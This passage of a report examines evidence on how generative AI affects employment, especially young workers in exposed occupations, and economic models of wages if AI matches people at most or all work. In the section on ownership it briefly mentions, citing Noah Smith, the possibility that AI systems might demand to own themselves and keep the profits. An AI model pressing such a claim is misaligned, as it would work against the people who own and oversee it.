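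Since 2022, employers have hired fewer young workers into the occupations most exposed to generative AI, so the loss has fallen on people trying to enter those occupations. Young workers already in them have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, as have young workers in the least exposed occupations.

About 57 percent of the firms' 22- to 25-year-olds worked in exposed occupations in 2022, so an 11 percent fall in their employment in those occupations removed about 6 percent of the age group's jobs. Growth in other occupations offset roughly two-thirds of that loss, leaving the age group's total employment 1.9 percent lower, while employment in every older age group grew. When AT&T stopped hiring young operators, the share of young women in work barely changed. The payroll records can't show whether the same is true now, because people these firms did not hire may have found jobs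 elsewhere.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. They used Anthropic's classification of conversations with its AI model, Claude, which records whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Occupations where people handed over tasks more often, by one standard deviation, had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds and 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30, with little difference among older workers. Where people mostly worked with the model, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers.

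This is the study's most direct evidence that AI is involved, but the classification is rough. Someone who asks Claude to write a whole program may be replacing a junior colleague or just finishing their own work sooner.

AI may affect beginners more because it is better at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures than at what they learn from years of practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, but this pattern is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

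### Other explanations for the gap

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs may have led firms to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

The next table shows how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. One column covers firms with records since 2018, and the other, firms with records since 2021.

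| Allowing for differences in | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the estimate. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office work.

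Another explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations hardly changes the result. The pandemic boom extended beyond technology, however. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by about November 2022, reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, which a simple return to normal would not have done.

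A general slowdown in hiring could also produce a gap, even if AI had no effect. Suppose an accounting firm hires only graduates, who start at 22, a warehouse hires at 18, and both cut hiring by a fifth. The accounting firm has fewer 22-year-olds within a year. The warehouse's 22-year-olds joined four years earlier, so their number does not fall until the smaller intake reaches that age. Exposed jobs more often need a degree, so a slowdown would reduce their number of 22- to 25-year-olds sooner than in other jobs. However, the study finds a similar gap in jobs that do not need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

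Education is the most serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the other, where the remainder is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The payroll data can't show whether the adjusted estimates are closer to AI's effect. They are closer if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be replacing the work that graduates learn to do at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the economists want to measure.

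The choice of exposure measure matters less for young workers. Under five alternative measures, their employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by actual use of Claude and found no effect on employment but 6.7 percent slower growth in real wages in highly exposed occupations. The employment result is consistent with the payroll study, which also finds little change when it pools all ages. The wage result conflicts with it, since base pay in that study's ADP records differs little by exposure. Edlich and Slok found the largest effects among the lowest-paid workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the slowdown might have happened anyway.

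National surveys show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13.2 points in a comparable calculation from ADP's records. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Some young people who would once have taken office jobs in a bank may therefore be doing office work in a hospital or a school. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for part of the difference.

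The decline is steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 percent in the most exposed occupations. This is consistent with an effect of AI, but those states may differ in other ways. Summarizing the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause. There is fairly strong evidence that young people are losing ground in white-collar industries, but not that AI accounts for most of the loss.

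### Two Danish studies of firms that adopted AI

A more direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that do not. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks.

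Two years after ChatGPT's release, the earnings and hours of workers who used AI chatbots had not changed relative to those of similar workers who did not. The estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. In Denmark too, young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut back more than others.

About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for AI use. These tasks are small examples of the new work that, in the task framework, offsets automation. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They had chosen to move, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to people who lose their jobs.

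*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), by three economists at Denmark's central bank, used later data and reached a less reassuring result. It identified firms that first used AI in 2023 from an official survey of IT use, then compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend using a national register of monthly wage payments. Employment at firms that adopted AI fell further below its earlier trend than employment at other firms did, by 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025. The shortfall was 25 percent in exposed occupations and 7 percent in other occupations. It came from less hiring rather than layoffs, and wages did not respond.

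The effect came entirely from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which employ too few people to affect the national total. Exposed industries in Denmark have lost jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that decline to firms adopting AI.

Timing probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Humlum and Vestergaard's records end in December 2024, and the effect in the central bank's study nearly doubled as its data extended into late 2025. The central bank's study also has a weakness, because small firms that have been growing fast often slow down whatever software they buy.

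Both comparisons can also miss jobs that disappear at firms that never adopted AI. Suppose a shop used to pay an agency to write its advertisements and now writes them with a chatbot. The shop keeps all its staff, while the agency, which has not adopted AI, hires one fewer copywriter. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would make AI look good for employment.

### Research assistants in economics

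Research assistants in economics clean data, write code and run the first estimates, often as a step towards a research career. AI systems can now do much of this work. In *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, Wallsten (2026) used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 working papers that the US National Bureau of Economic Research issued between January 2018 and October 2026. The models recorded whether each paper's authors thanked a person for research assistance and whether they said they had used AI.

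The share of economics papers with a research assistant in the acknowledgments fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT's release to 37 percent afterwards. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall was only 2 to 2.5 percentage points, which is on the border of statistical significance. Economists who published in both periods became 3 to 5 points less likely to thank an assistant, so the decline is not only due to a change in who wrote papers.

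Papers that thanked any assistants named as many as before, and each assistant appeared in no more papers than before. If the acknowledgments are accurate, some economists have stopped using assistants, while the rest use them as they always did.

It is not clear that AI caused the decline in thanks to research assistants. About one paper in twenty now mentions using AI, but outside the series on statistical methods, these papers are not concentrated in the fields where thanks have declined. The change is sharpest in the methods series, where only 2 of the 28 papers in 2026 included thanks to a research assistant and 8 reported AI use. Wallsten warns that this group is small and that he noticed it only after looking at every field, which makes a chance result more likely.

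Acknowledgments are also an indirect measure of employment, since economists may change whom they thank without changing whom they hire. Humlum and Vestergaard thank a person and an AI system, Claude Code, in the same sentence for "excellent research assistance". Because papers take time to appear, those from 2026 partly reflect staffing decisions made a year or more earlier. A fall of 3 points is small for a job so exposed to AI, but the newest systems' effect may not have appeared yet.

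### What happened to people who lost exposed jobs

Evidence on existing workers who lost their jobs is newer and more limited. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they were also about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their job. These gaps are in addition to the usual effects of a layoff, because the comparison group had also been laid off.

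Among workers displaced from jobs exposed to generative AI, those aged 35 or over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, and those under 35 took about three weeks longer. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs before then and was less likely to need a second job alongside the new one.

Mei used the federal survey of displaced workers, which covers more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Only some of them had worked in exposed occupations, and fewer still had lost their jobs since 2025. The latest survey took place in January 2026, when only people laid off around the start of 2025 had been looking for a full year. The 10-point figure must therefore rest on few people or on some extrapolation. Mei also classified workers by occupation, not by why they were laid off. An accountant whose employer went bankrupt counts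 as displaced from an exposed job, and would struggle to find work in a slow market for accountants whether or not AI had caused the slowdown.

Mei described the new results as "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier waves of technology. He and Jessica Rindels had studied those waves by following more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s. They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980. Over the ten years after losing a job in one of them, workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

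Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that these workers tended to move into more routine jobs that needed less analysis and less contact with people. In recessions, the gap in time unemployed between them and other displaced workers grew by another three weeks. Younger, university-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the rest because they changed occupation more easily and moved into more skilled work. Wages grew about 2 points more over the decade for workers who took a vocational course within three years, though those who enroll may already be more determined or better off.

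It is too early to know whether people displaced from AI-exposed jobs will follow the same route. If they do, many could end up in routine office work that AI can also do. Similarly, low-wage American factory workers moved from one industry hit by Chinese imports to another that was hit later. Even the Danish workers who changed occupation by choice moved most often into IT support and clerical work, which are highly exposed to AI.

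Younger displaced workers recover faster, which Mei finds encouraging given fears that AI will hurt recent graduates most. But a survey of displaced workers includes only people who had a job to lose. A 30-year-old programmer may find another job within weeks of a layoff while a 22-year-old with the same degree never gets a first one. The Goldman and ADP results are compatible because Goldman's cover people who already had jobs, while ADP's mainly concern people entering the workforce.

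### Why employers' and workers' explanations are weak evidence

News reports on AI layoffs often use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a summary of the latest count on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, puts cuts attributed to AI at 142,393 for January to November 2026, or 21 percent of the total. The table shows how much the monthly figures vary. The September figures and the October figure for cuts attributed to AI come from subtracting one running total from the next.

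| Month in 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Employers attributed only 142 job cuts to AI in December 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), yet from March to July 2026 AI was the leading reason every month. A few large announcements can move the total sharply, so its sixteenfold rise between October and November does not reflect an equal change in what AI can do. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. That plan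 probably accounts for much of the rise. Since the company has until 2030, it may eliminate many of the jobs as people retire or quit.

Employers also have reasons to choose one explanation for layoffs over another. Blaming AI makes a company sound modern and efficient to investors, while citing falling sales suggests it is in trouble. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because it would anger their staff or customers. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the data firm Lightcast that a plan for AI layoffs must name the work that AI changes. Without that detail, it is hard to tell whether AI took over a job or the company could no longer afford it.

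There is some sign that AI is affecting more industries. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said consumer-products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI. Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026) reports that Goldman's Sarah Dong finds the damage concentrated in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology.

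Even taken at face value, announced AI cuts account for a small share of displacement. The federal survey found 7.4 million displaced workers from 2023 to 2025, or about 2.5 million a year. At 2026's pace, announced AI cuts would come to about 155,000 a year, or 6 percent of that. The count also leaves out the change that the payroll studies find most clearly, a drop in graduate recruiting, because companies don't announce reduced hiring as layoffs.

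Workers' own reports of time savings have different problems. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff to use them, 19 percent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet even users who reported large gains had the same recorded hours and earnings as comparable workers who did not use chatbots. They may have overestimated the time they saved, since few people time a task both with and without a chatbot. Or they may have saved the time and spent it on something else, as 85 percent of users said they did. In either case, an economist can't tell from these reports how many people the employer will want next year.

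Laid-off workers can't judge the cause much better. A customer service agent may know that the company installed a chatbot in March and dismissed half the team in June, but not whether it had also lost a big client. If the manager blamed AI, the agent will probably repeat that in a survey, and the employer's explanation may then be counted twice, as if the agent's answer were independent evidence.

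## Wages if AI matched people at most cognitive work

In one scenario, AI systems can do most cognitive tasks, such as programming, accounting and legal research, as well as people do. People are still better at some other cognitive tasks, and still do most physical work because robots can't do it or would cost too much. In a stronger scenario, machines can do everything people are now paid to do, including physical work. Wages could rise in the first scenario and collapse in the second. Writers use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for both, which makes their predictions hard to compare.

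The long-run wage is what people earn once firms have had time to build machines and workers to change jobs. Pay could be much lower in the years before that. An AI system that does a job as well as a person may still not replace that person, because it may cost more to run.

### The case for high wages

Noah Smith of Noahpinion expects people to still have work even if AI becomes better than them at every task, because compute will be scarce and its owners will save it for more valuable uses. He thinks this work could pay well because AI would make customers rich. If output per person reached $10 million a year, a $300 haircut or a $2,000 doctor's appointment would seem cheap.

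Smith thinks cheaper chips would not change this, because a richer society also values AI's best uses more. Using AI to cut hair instead would mean giving up more and more value.

He is more worried about energy and land, which people also need, and favours laws to limit data centres' use of both. But he doubts that energy is the main limit on the supply of compute. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so the obstacles seem to lie in chipmaking itself. People compete with AI for farmland, but not for chipmaking equipment.

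Maxwell Tabarrok, who argued that people and AI are much less alike than horses and engines were, also notes that workers have received roughly 50 to 60 percent of income for at least two hundred years. Their share has stayed in that range even though machines now do almost everything that people did in 1800. The incomes of less skilled workers also rose even as growing populations, cities and trade exposed them to competition from millions of people who are better at every task.

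The second comparison is weak because skilled people take two decades to raise, while a company could add a million AI workers by buying the chips to run them. Skilled people also spend most of what they earn on things that other people make. Labour's steady share of income is better evidence, but it comes from a period when there were always plenty of tasks that only people could do.

### Pay while some tasks still need people

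Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model what happens to wages as those tasks run out. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, only people can do the rest, and the level rises over time. Output is

Y = A·[∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

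Here y(i) is the amount of task i done, A is the state of technology, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh set it below 1, so a shortage of any one task limits how much the others can add to output.

Now let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers, where one machine does as much as one worker. While workers are scarce, output and the wage are

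Y = A·[K^((σ−1)/σ)·Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ)·(Y/L)^(1/σ)·(1−Φ)^(1/σ)

The wage rises with output per worker, Y/L, and falls as the share of tasks only people can do, 1−Φ, shrinks. It stays above the return on a machine, A, only while Φ is below K/(K+L). Beyond that point there are too many people for those tasks, so some must do work that machines can also do, and everyone's wage drops to A.

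Suppose σ is 0.5 and A is $20,000 a year, so output is A/(Φ²/K + (1−Φ)²/L). At the start, machines can do half of all tasks and there are three machines per worker, so output is $60,000 per worker and pay is $45,000. The table shows what happens as automation spreads, first if nobody builds more machines, and then if firms keep adding machines until each one earns $5,000 a year, as it did at the start. The top row shows the same economy before any automation.

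| Tasks automated | Pay, no new machines | Labour's share of income | Pay, machines added | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20,000 | 100% | $20,000 | 100% |
| 50% | $45,000 | 75% | $45,000 | 75% |
| 60% | $40,800 | 57% | $61,250 | 70% |
| 75% | $20,000 | 25% | $125,000 | 62.5% |
| 90% | $20,000 | 25% | $605,000 | 55% |
| 100% | $20,000 | 25% | $20,000 | falls towards 0% |

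When firms add machines, workers who do the last tenth of tasks earn $605,000, because the output of 99 machines depends on each worker. When machines can do that tenth too, pay drops to $20,000. Korinek and Suh prove that the actual path of wages lies between these two cases, because firms build machines gradually.

In the long run, wages depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. Korinek and Suh consider four scenarios. In the first, tasks have no maximum complexity and enough of them are very complex, so people always have something left to do and wages can rise forever. If the limits of the human brain cap that complexity, machines eventually reach the cap and wages collapse. Two of the scenarios assume this, one with full automation after 20 years and the other after five. In the fourth, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many hard ones. Wages collapse,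 then recover once firms have built enough machines.

New jobs may not keep people from running out of tasks that machines can't do. Korinek and Suh point out that "prompt engineering", a job that generative AI created, consists of old tasks such as deciding what one wants, writing a request and judging the reply. If machines can already do such tasks, they can do most new jobs made from them. But society could reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything.

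AI that matched people at most cognitive tasks would still leave physical work and some cognitive work for people, so the last row of the table would not apply. Average pay could then rise a great deal if firms built enough machines. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, support this view for new technology in general. Under assumptions they consider plausible, average wages rise if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in the data. They also find it unlikely that new technology would lower every worker's wage.

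Competing firms buy machines until the last one earns only an ordinary return, so the rest of the gain goes to whatever they cannot buy more of. If that is only labour, wages rise. If it also includes land, landowners take part of the gain. If machines can do all the work, labour is no longer scarce.

### How close a substitute AI would be

Korinek and Suh treat a machine as either able or unable to do a task. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, instead allows AI to be a better or worse substitute for workers in general. With M for AI capital (the AI systems and equipment that firms own), H for hours of human work, K for other capital and φ for AI's productivity, output is

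Y = K^α·[H^ρ + (φM)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ measures how easily AI replaces workers, rather than how easily one task replaces another. If other capital and hours stay the same, a one percent increase in AI capital changes the wage by (1−α−ρ)·s percent, where s is AI's share of the income that workers and AI earn together. The (1−α)·s part is the productivity effect, which equals the percent rise in output per worker, and the ρ·s part is the displacement effect. The wage falls only if ρ is greater than 1−α, or equivalently if σ is greater than 1/α, which is about 3.03 when α is 0.33.

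In Wabenga Yango's main case, σ is 2 and s is 0.206. A 10 percent increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, while labour's share of income falls by about 1 percent. If σ were 5 and nothing else changed, the same formula would give a 0.27 percent fall in wages. Labour's share falls whenever σ is above 1, so if σ is between 1 and 3.03, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income.

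Wabenga Yango considers values above 3.03 implausible because estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates are mostly for buildings, vehicles and older machines, and he acknowledges that direct estimates for AI are scarce. AI that could do most cognitive tasks as well as people would be a much closer substitute for people in those tasks than a lorry is for its driver. The threshold is useful, but the existing estimates are weak evidence of whether such an AI would cross it. The calculation also holds other capital fixed, and wages would be higher if firms built more offices, factories and equipment for workers to use.

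An average wage can also hide large differences between workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into those whom AI can replace, those who help to build AI, and everyone else. In the model, the first group's wage equals the price of AI that does the same work, so it falls as AI gets cheaper. The third group's wage rises in line with total output, and the wage of those who help to build AI rises faster still.

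The wage gap between builders and replaceable workers grows very quickly as AI becomes more productive. If builders contribute half of the labour that goes into making AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of their wage to that of replaceable workers. Retraining some replaceable workers as builders benefits those workers, but it does not change this ratio while AI is still replacing workers. It lowers builders' pay and also makes AI cheaper, which lowers the pay of the remaining replaceable workers in proportion.

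Replaceable workers' pay can eventually start rising again if they are also useful in making AI, for example by checking its output. Otherwise it keeps falling. Much depends on how large each group is. Jackson and Kanik count doctors, teachers and managers among the workers whom AI does not replace, but if AI matched people at most cognitive tasks, much of their work would be replaceable too. The model also does not include moves such as a replaced clerk becoming a nurse. Such moves would help the clerks, but the extra competition would hold down nurses' pay.

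### Pay when machines can do everything

In Restrepo's model, computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through the machines they control. He separates bottleneck work, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work might include energy production and science, while supplementary work might include crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

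If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A·(Q + Σ CEU(s)·H(s))

Q is the total amount of compute, H(s) is the number of people with skill s, and CEU(s) is the compute needed to replicate one of them at the most demanding work they do. A is now the output of one unit of compute. Total output is the sum of what compute and people produce, so the economy no longer needs people in order to use more compute. A worker with skill s earns A·CEU(s). If replicating an accountant takes two units of compute and each unit produces $10,000 a year, the accountant earns $20,000 a year whether the economy has a thousand units or a billion. Supplementary work that people reserve for humans pays less than this.

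Restrepo's basic model is less hopeful than Smith's argument. Smith expects the value of compute to keep rising as society gets richer, which would raise the limit on pay. In Restrepo's model, that value settles at A because extra compute expands every kind of bottleneck work together, so none becomes unusually scarce. Wages stop growing while output continues to rise.

Wages can still grow if computers also do science. Restrepo adds a level of knowledge, Z, that multiplies all output, so the wage formula becomes Z·A·CEU(s). If compute grows by g percent a year, knowledge grows by g/β percent, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With g at 10 and β at 2, wages rise by 5 percent a year and output by 15 percent, so workers' share of income shrinks towards zero even as their wages rise. Korinek and Suh also find that automating innovation can raise wages.

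Restrepo also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they did before AGI, they would produce as much as they used to earn. In a competitive economy that uses its resources efficiently, the move cannot raise total output, so these workers must have been producing and earning at least that much outside the zone. Some groups can still lose, because the proof is about total wages.

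Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question how reassuring this is in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo. Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, but today's is already partly automated. In the table above, pay is $20,000 both before any automation and after full automation, which is consistent with the proof. But someone who earns $45,000 when half of all tasks are automated loses more than half their pay by the time all tasks are. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that workers would always earn what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

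The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources. If production needs land as well, workers in the separate zone have to compete with the AGI economy for it. Restrepo thinks that this could make workers as a group somewhat worse off, but that AGI would limit the damage by helping to expand the supply of energy and usable land.

### Land and wages below subsistence

Land matters most in the argument of Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by the research group Epoch AI. He defines AGI as technology that can replace people in all work, physical tasks included, so his argument also concerns the stronger scenario. With W for land, his production function is

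Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where a + b + c = 1

An AGI system that does a worker's job counts as more labour, L. The wage is the output that one more worker adds, a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, K is capital and W is land. If labour and capital both grow n-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by n^(−c), so it falls.

In the economy in the table, pay is $20,000 after full automation. Suppose AGI workers and their equipment then multiply until there is a thousand times as much labour and capital. In Restrepo's basic model, which has no land, pay stays at $20,000. In Barnett's model with c at 0.1, it falls by half, to about $10,000, because a thousand times as many workers and machines share the same land. The assumption about land is the only difference between the two cases, and if it costs $15,000 a year to live, people can support themselves from work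 in the first but not in the second.

Better technology could prevent the fall, but in this example A would have to double to keep pay at $20,000. Barnett thinks faster innovation may well keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. But he does not think innovation can continue forever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more AGI workers would push wages down.

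Before the Industrial Revolution, wages had a floor. If they fell below what people needed to live, workers died, and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. AGI would remove this floor because firms could replace the missing workers with machines. Wages could then fall to the cost of running an AGI system, which may use less energy than a person for the same work. Demand for land from a large population of machines might also raise its price until most workers could not afford food.

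Barnett guesses that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The limits of physics are weak support for the 20-year estimate, because they could be thousands of years away. A collapse within 20 years would more likely happen because AGI systems multiply much faster than factories, roads and railways, leaving too little equipment for everyone. The "no new machines" column of the table shows a similar problem, in which automation spreads faster than firms can build the machines to use it.

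Barnett, too, notes that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, but he stresses that his forecast is about wages rather than well-being. People could live well on dividends, government benefits or charity even if nobody could live on their wages.

### Is compute scarce enough to protect wages?

In both Smith's and Restrepo's arguments, pay depends on the cost of compute. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing power grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007 and has grown about another thousandfold since.

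Compute still looks scarce when measured by how many human brains it could imitate. By the estimates Restrepo uses, the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18, so the computers could imitate only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If total computing power kept growing at its average pace since 2007, it would take roughly 25 to 40 years to match four billion brains. But an AI system does not have to imitate a whole brain to write a contract, and may need far less computing to do so.

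Prices are a more direct test, because a worker cannot charge more than AI costs for the same work. Wabenga Yango cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent. These rates imply that the cost of a given amount of AI output fell by nearly 90 percent a year, so work that cost $50 one year would cost about $6 the next. Quality is hard to measure, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the fall was clearly very large.

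As Smith predicted, people found more uses for AI as it got cheaper, and spending more than doubled each year. The price still fell, partly because better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a task. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in training compute would have. More efficient hardware contributed a further 45-fold. In Restrepo's terms, better algorithms lower CEU(s), the compute needed to replace a worker, so the limit on pay can fall even without more chips.

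The price may not keep falling this fast. Thompson and colleagues argue that chips are approaching the limits of miniaturisation and that algorithms will eventually reach limits too. For ordinary microprocessors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar dropped from 48 percent in 1994–2004 to 8 percent in 2008–2013. Thompson and colleagues think AI may remain more expensive than people for many tasks long after it can do them.

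People could keep earning good wages for work that AI can do if progress stopped while AI was still expensive, but recent prices give little reason to count on that. Workers in the most exposed cognitive jobs have better prospects moving to work that AI cannot do, if such work exists, than relying on compute to stay expensive.

### Wages, labour's share and ownership

Wages, labour's share of income and the income people live on can move in different directions. In the table with machines added, pay rises from $45,000 to $605,000 as automation increases from 50 to 90 percent, while labour's share falls from 75 to 55 percent. A falling labour share is therefore not evidence that workers are getting poorer. Workers can also have a high share and low pay when total income is small. Before any automation, workers in the example receive all the income and earn $20,000.

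Automating the last tenth of tasks instead cuts pay. With 99 machines per worker, pay falls from $605,000 to $20,000, even though output per worker rises from $1.1 million to $2 million. Each machine now earns its owner $20,000 a year instead of $5,000. A worker who owns no machines loses nearly all their income, while the income of one who owns 99, the average number, rises from $1.1 million to $2 million. Workers who own fewer than 39 machines are worse off, and those who own more are better off.

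The models do not predict who will own the machines. Jackson and Kanik's basic model leaves out this question because workers make the AI and wages add up to the whole of output. Smith worries that a few owners of AI infrastructure could become enormously rich while everyone else gets a small raise. He also mentions that AI systems might one day demand to own themselves, in which case the profits might not go to people.

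Governments could redistribute some of the gains. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. Governments could also slow automation. Korinek and Suh calculate that this could bring workers large gains if AGI would otherwise arrive, but it would mean giving up a growing fraction of output.

Jackson and Kanik examine taxes on the workers who gain most from AI. Keeping replaced workers at their old standard of living requires a tax rate that rises at first and may later fall, because the taxed workers' incomes eventually grow faster than the replaced workers' shortfall. Giving replaced workers an equal share of the growth requires a rate that keeps rising as AI improves. Their calculation assumes that people work just as much however high the tax is, which is unlikely at very high rates.

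## Which jobs could take in displaced cognitive workers, and how fast

If AI could do most cognitive work as well and as cheaply as people, but robots still could not do most physical work, pay for the remaining human work could eventually rise a lot. Before then, millions of office workers would have to find jobs in fields such as construction, care and catering, where pay is usually lower and openings are limited.

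### How many people do cognitive work

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* divides the 170 million American jobs of 2024 into 22 groups, which the table combines into four. Typical pay is the average of the groups' median wages, weighted by number of jobs.

| Kind of work | Jobs | Share | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly cognitive: management, business, computing, engineering, science, law, arts and media, office support | 58.3 million | 34% | $81,000 |
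| Mixed: health professionals, teaching, social services, sales | 37.6 million | 22% | $57,000 |
| Mainly physical: construction, repair, factories, transport, cleaning, farming | 44.0 million | 26% | $47,000 |
| In-person service and care: care aides, food service, security, personal services | 30.0 million | 18% | $37,000 |

The sorting is rough because some managers spend their days on building sites, and a salesperson may work at a till or sell software by phone. Counting half of the mixed group as cognitive would raise the first figure to 77 million. The pay figures assume full-time work, so they overstate what a part-time waiter earns.

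The last two rows together cover 74 million jobs with typical pay of about $43,000, just over half that of cognitive work. How much pay a displaced worker would lose depends heavily on the old job. Office support workers, who make up a third of the cognitive group, have a median wage of $46,320 and would lose about 8 percent by moving into transport. Someone earning the median wage in business and finance would lose 28 percent by moving into construction and 58 percent by moving into food service.

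So far, lower-paid jobs seem to be going first. Levanon points out that in federal figures for 2025, clerical and sales employment fell sharply while much professional and managerial employment grew faster, although two widely used rankings had rated much professional work at least as exposed to AI as clerical and sales work. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a new Bureau of Labor Statistics classification, combines five such measures, but the Bureau warns that high exposure is not a forecast of job losses.

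### What a large inflow would do to pay

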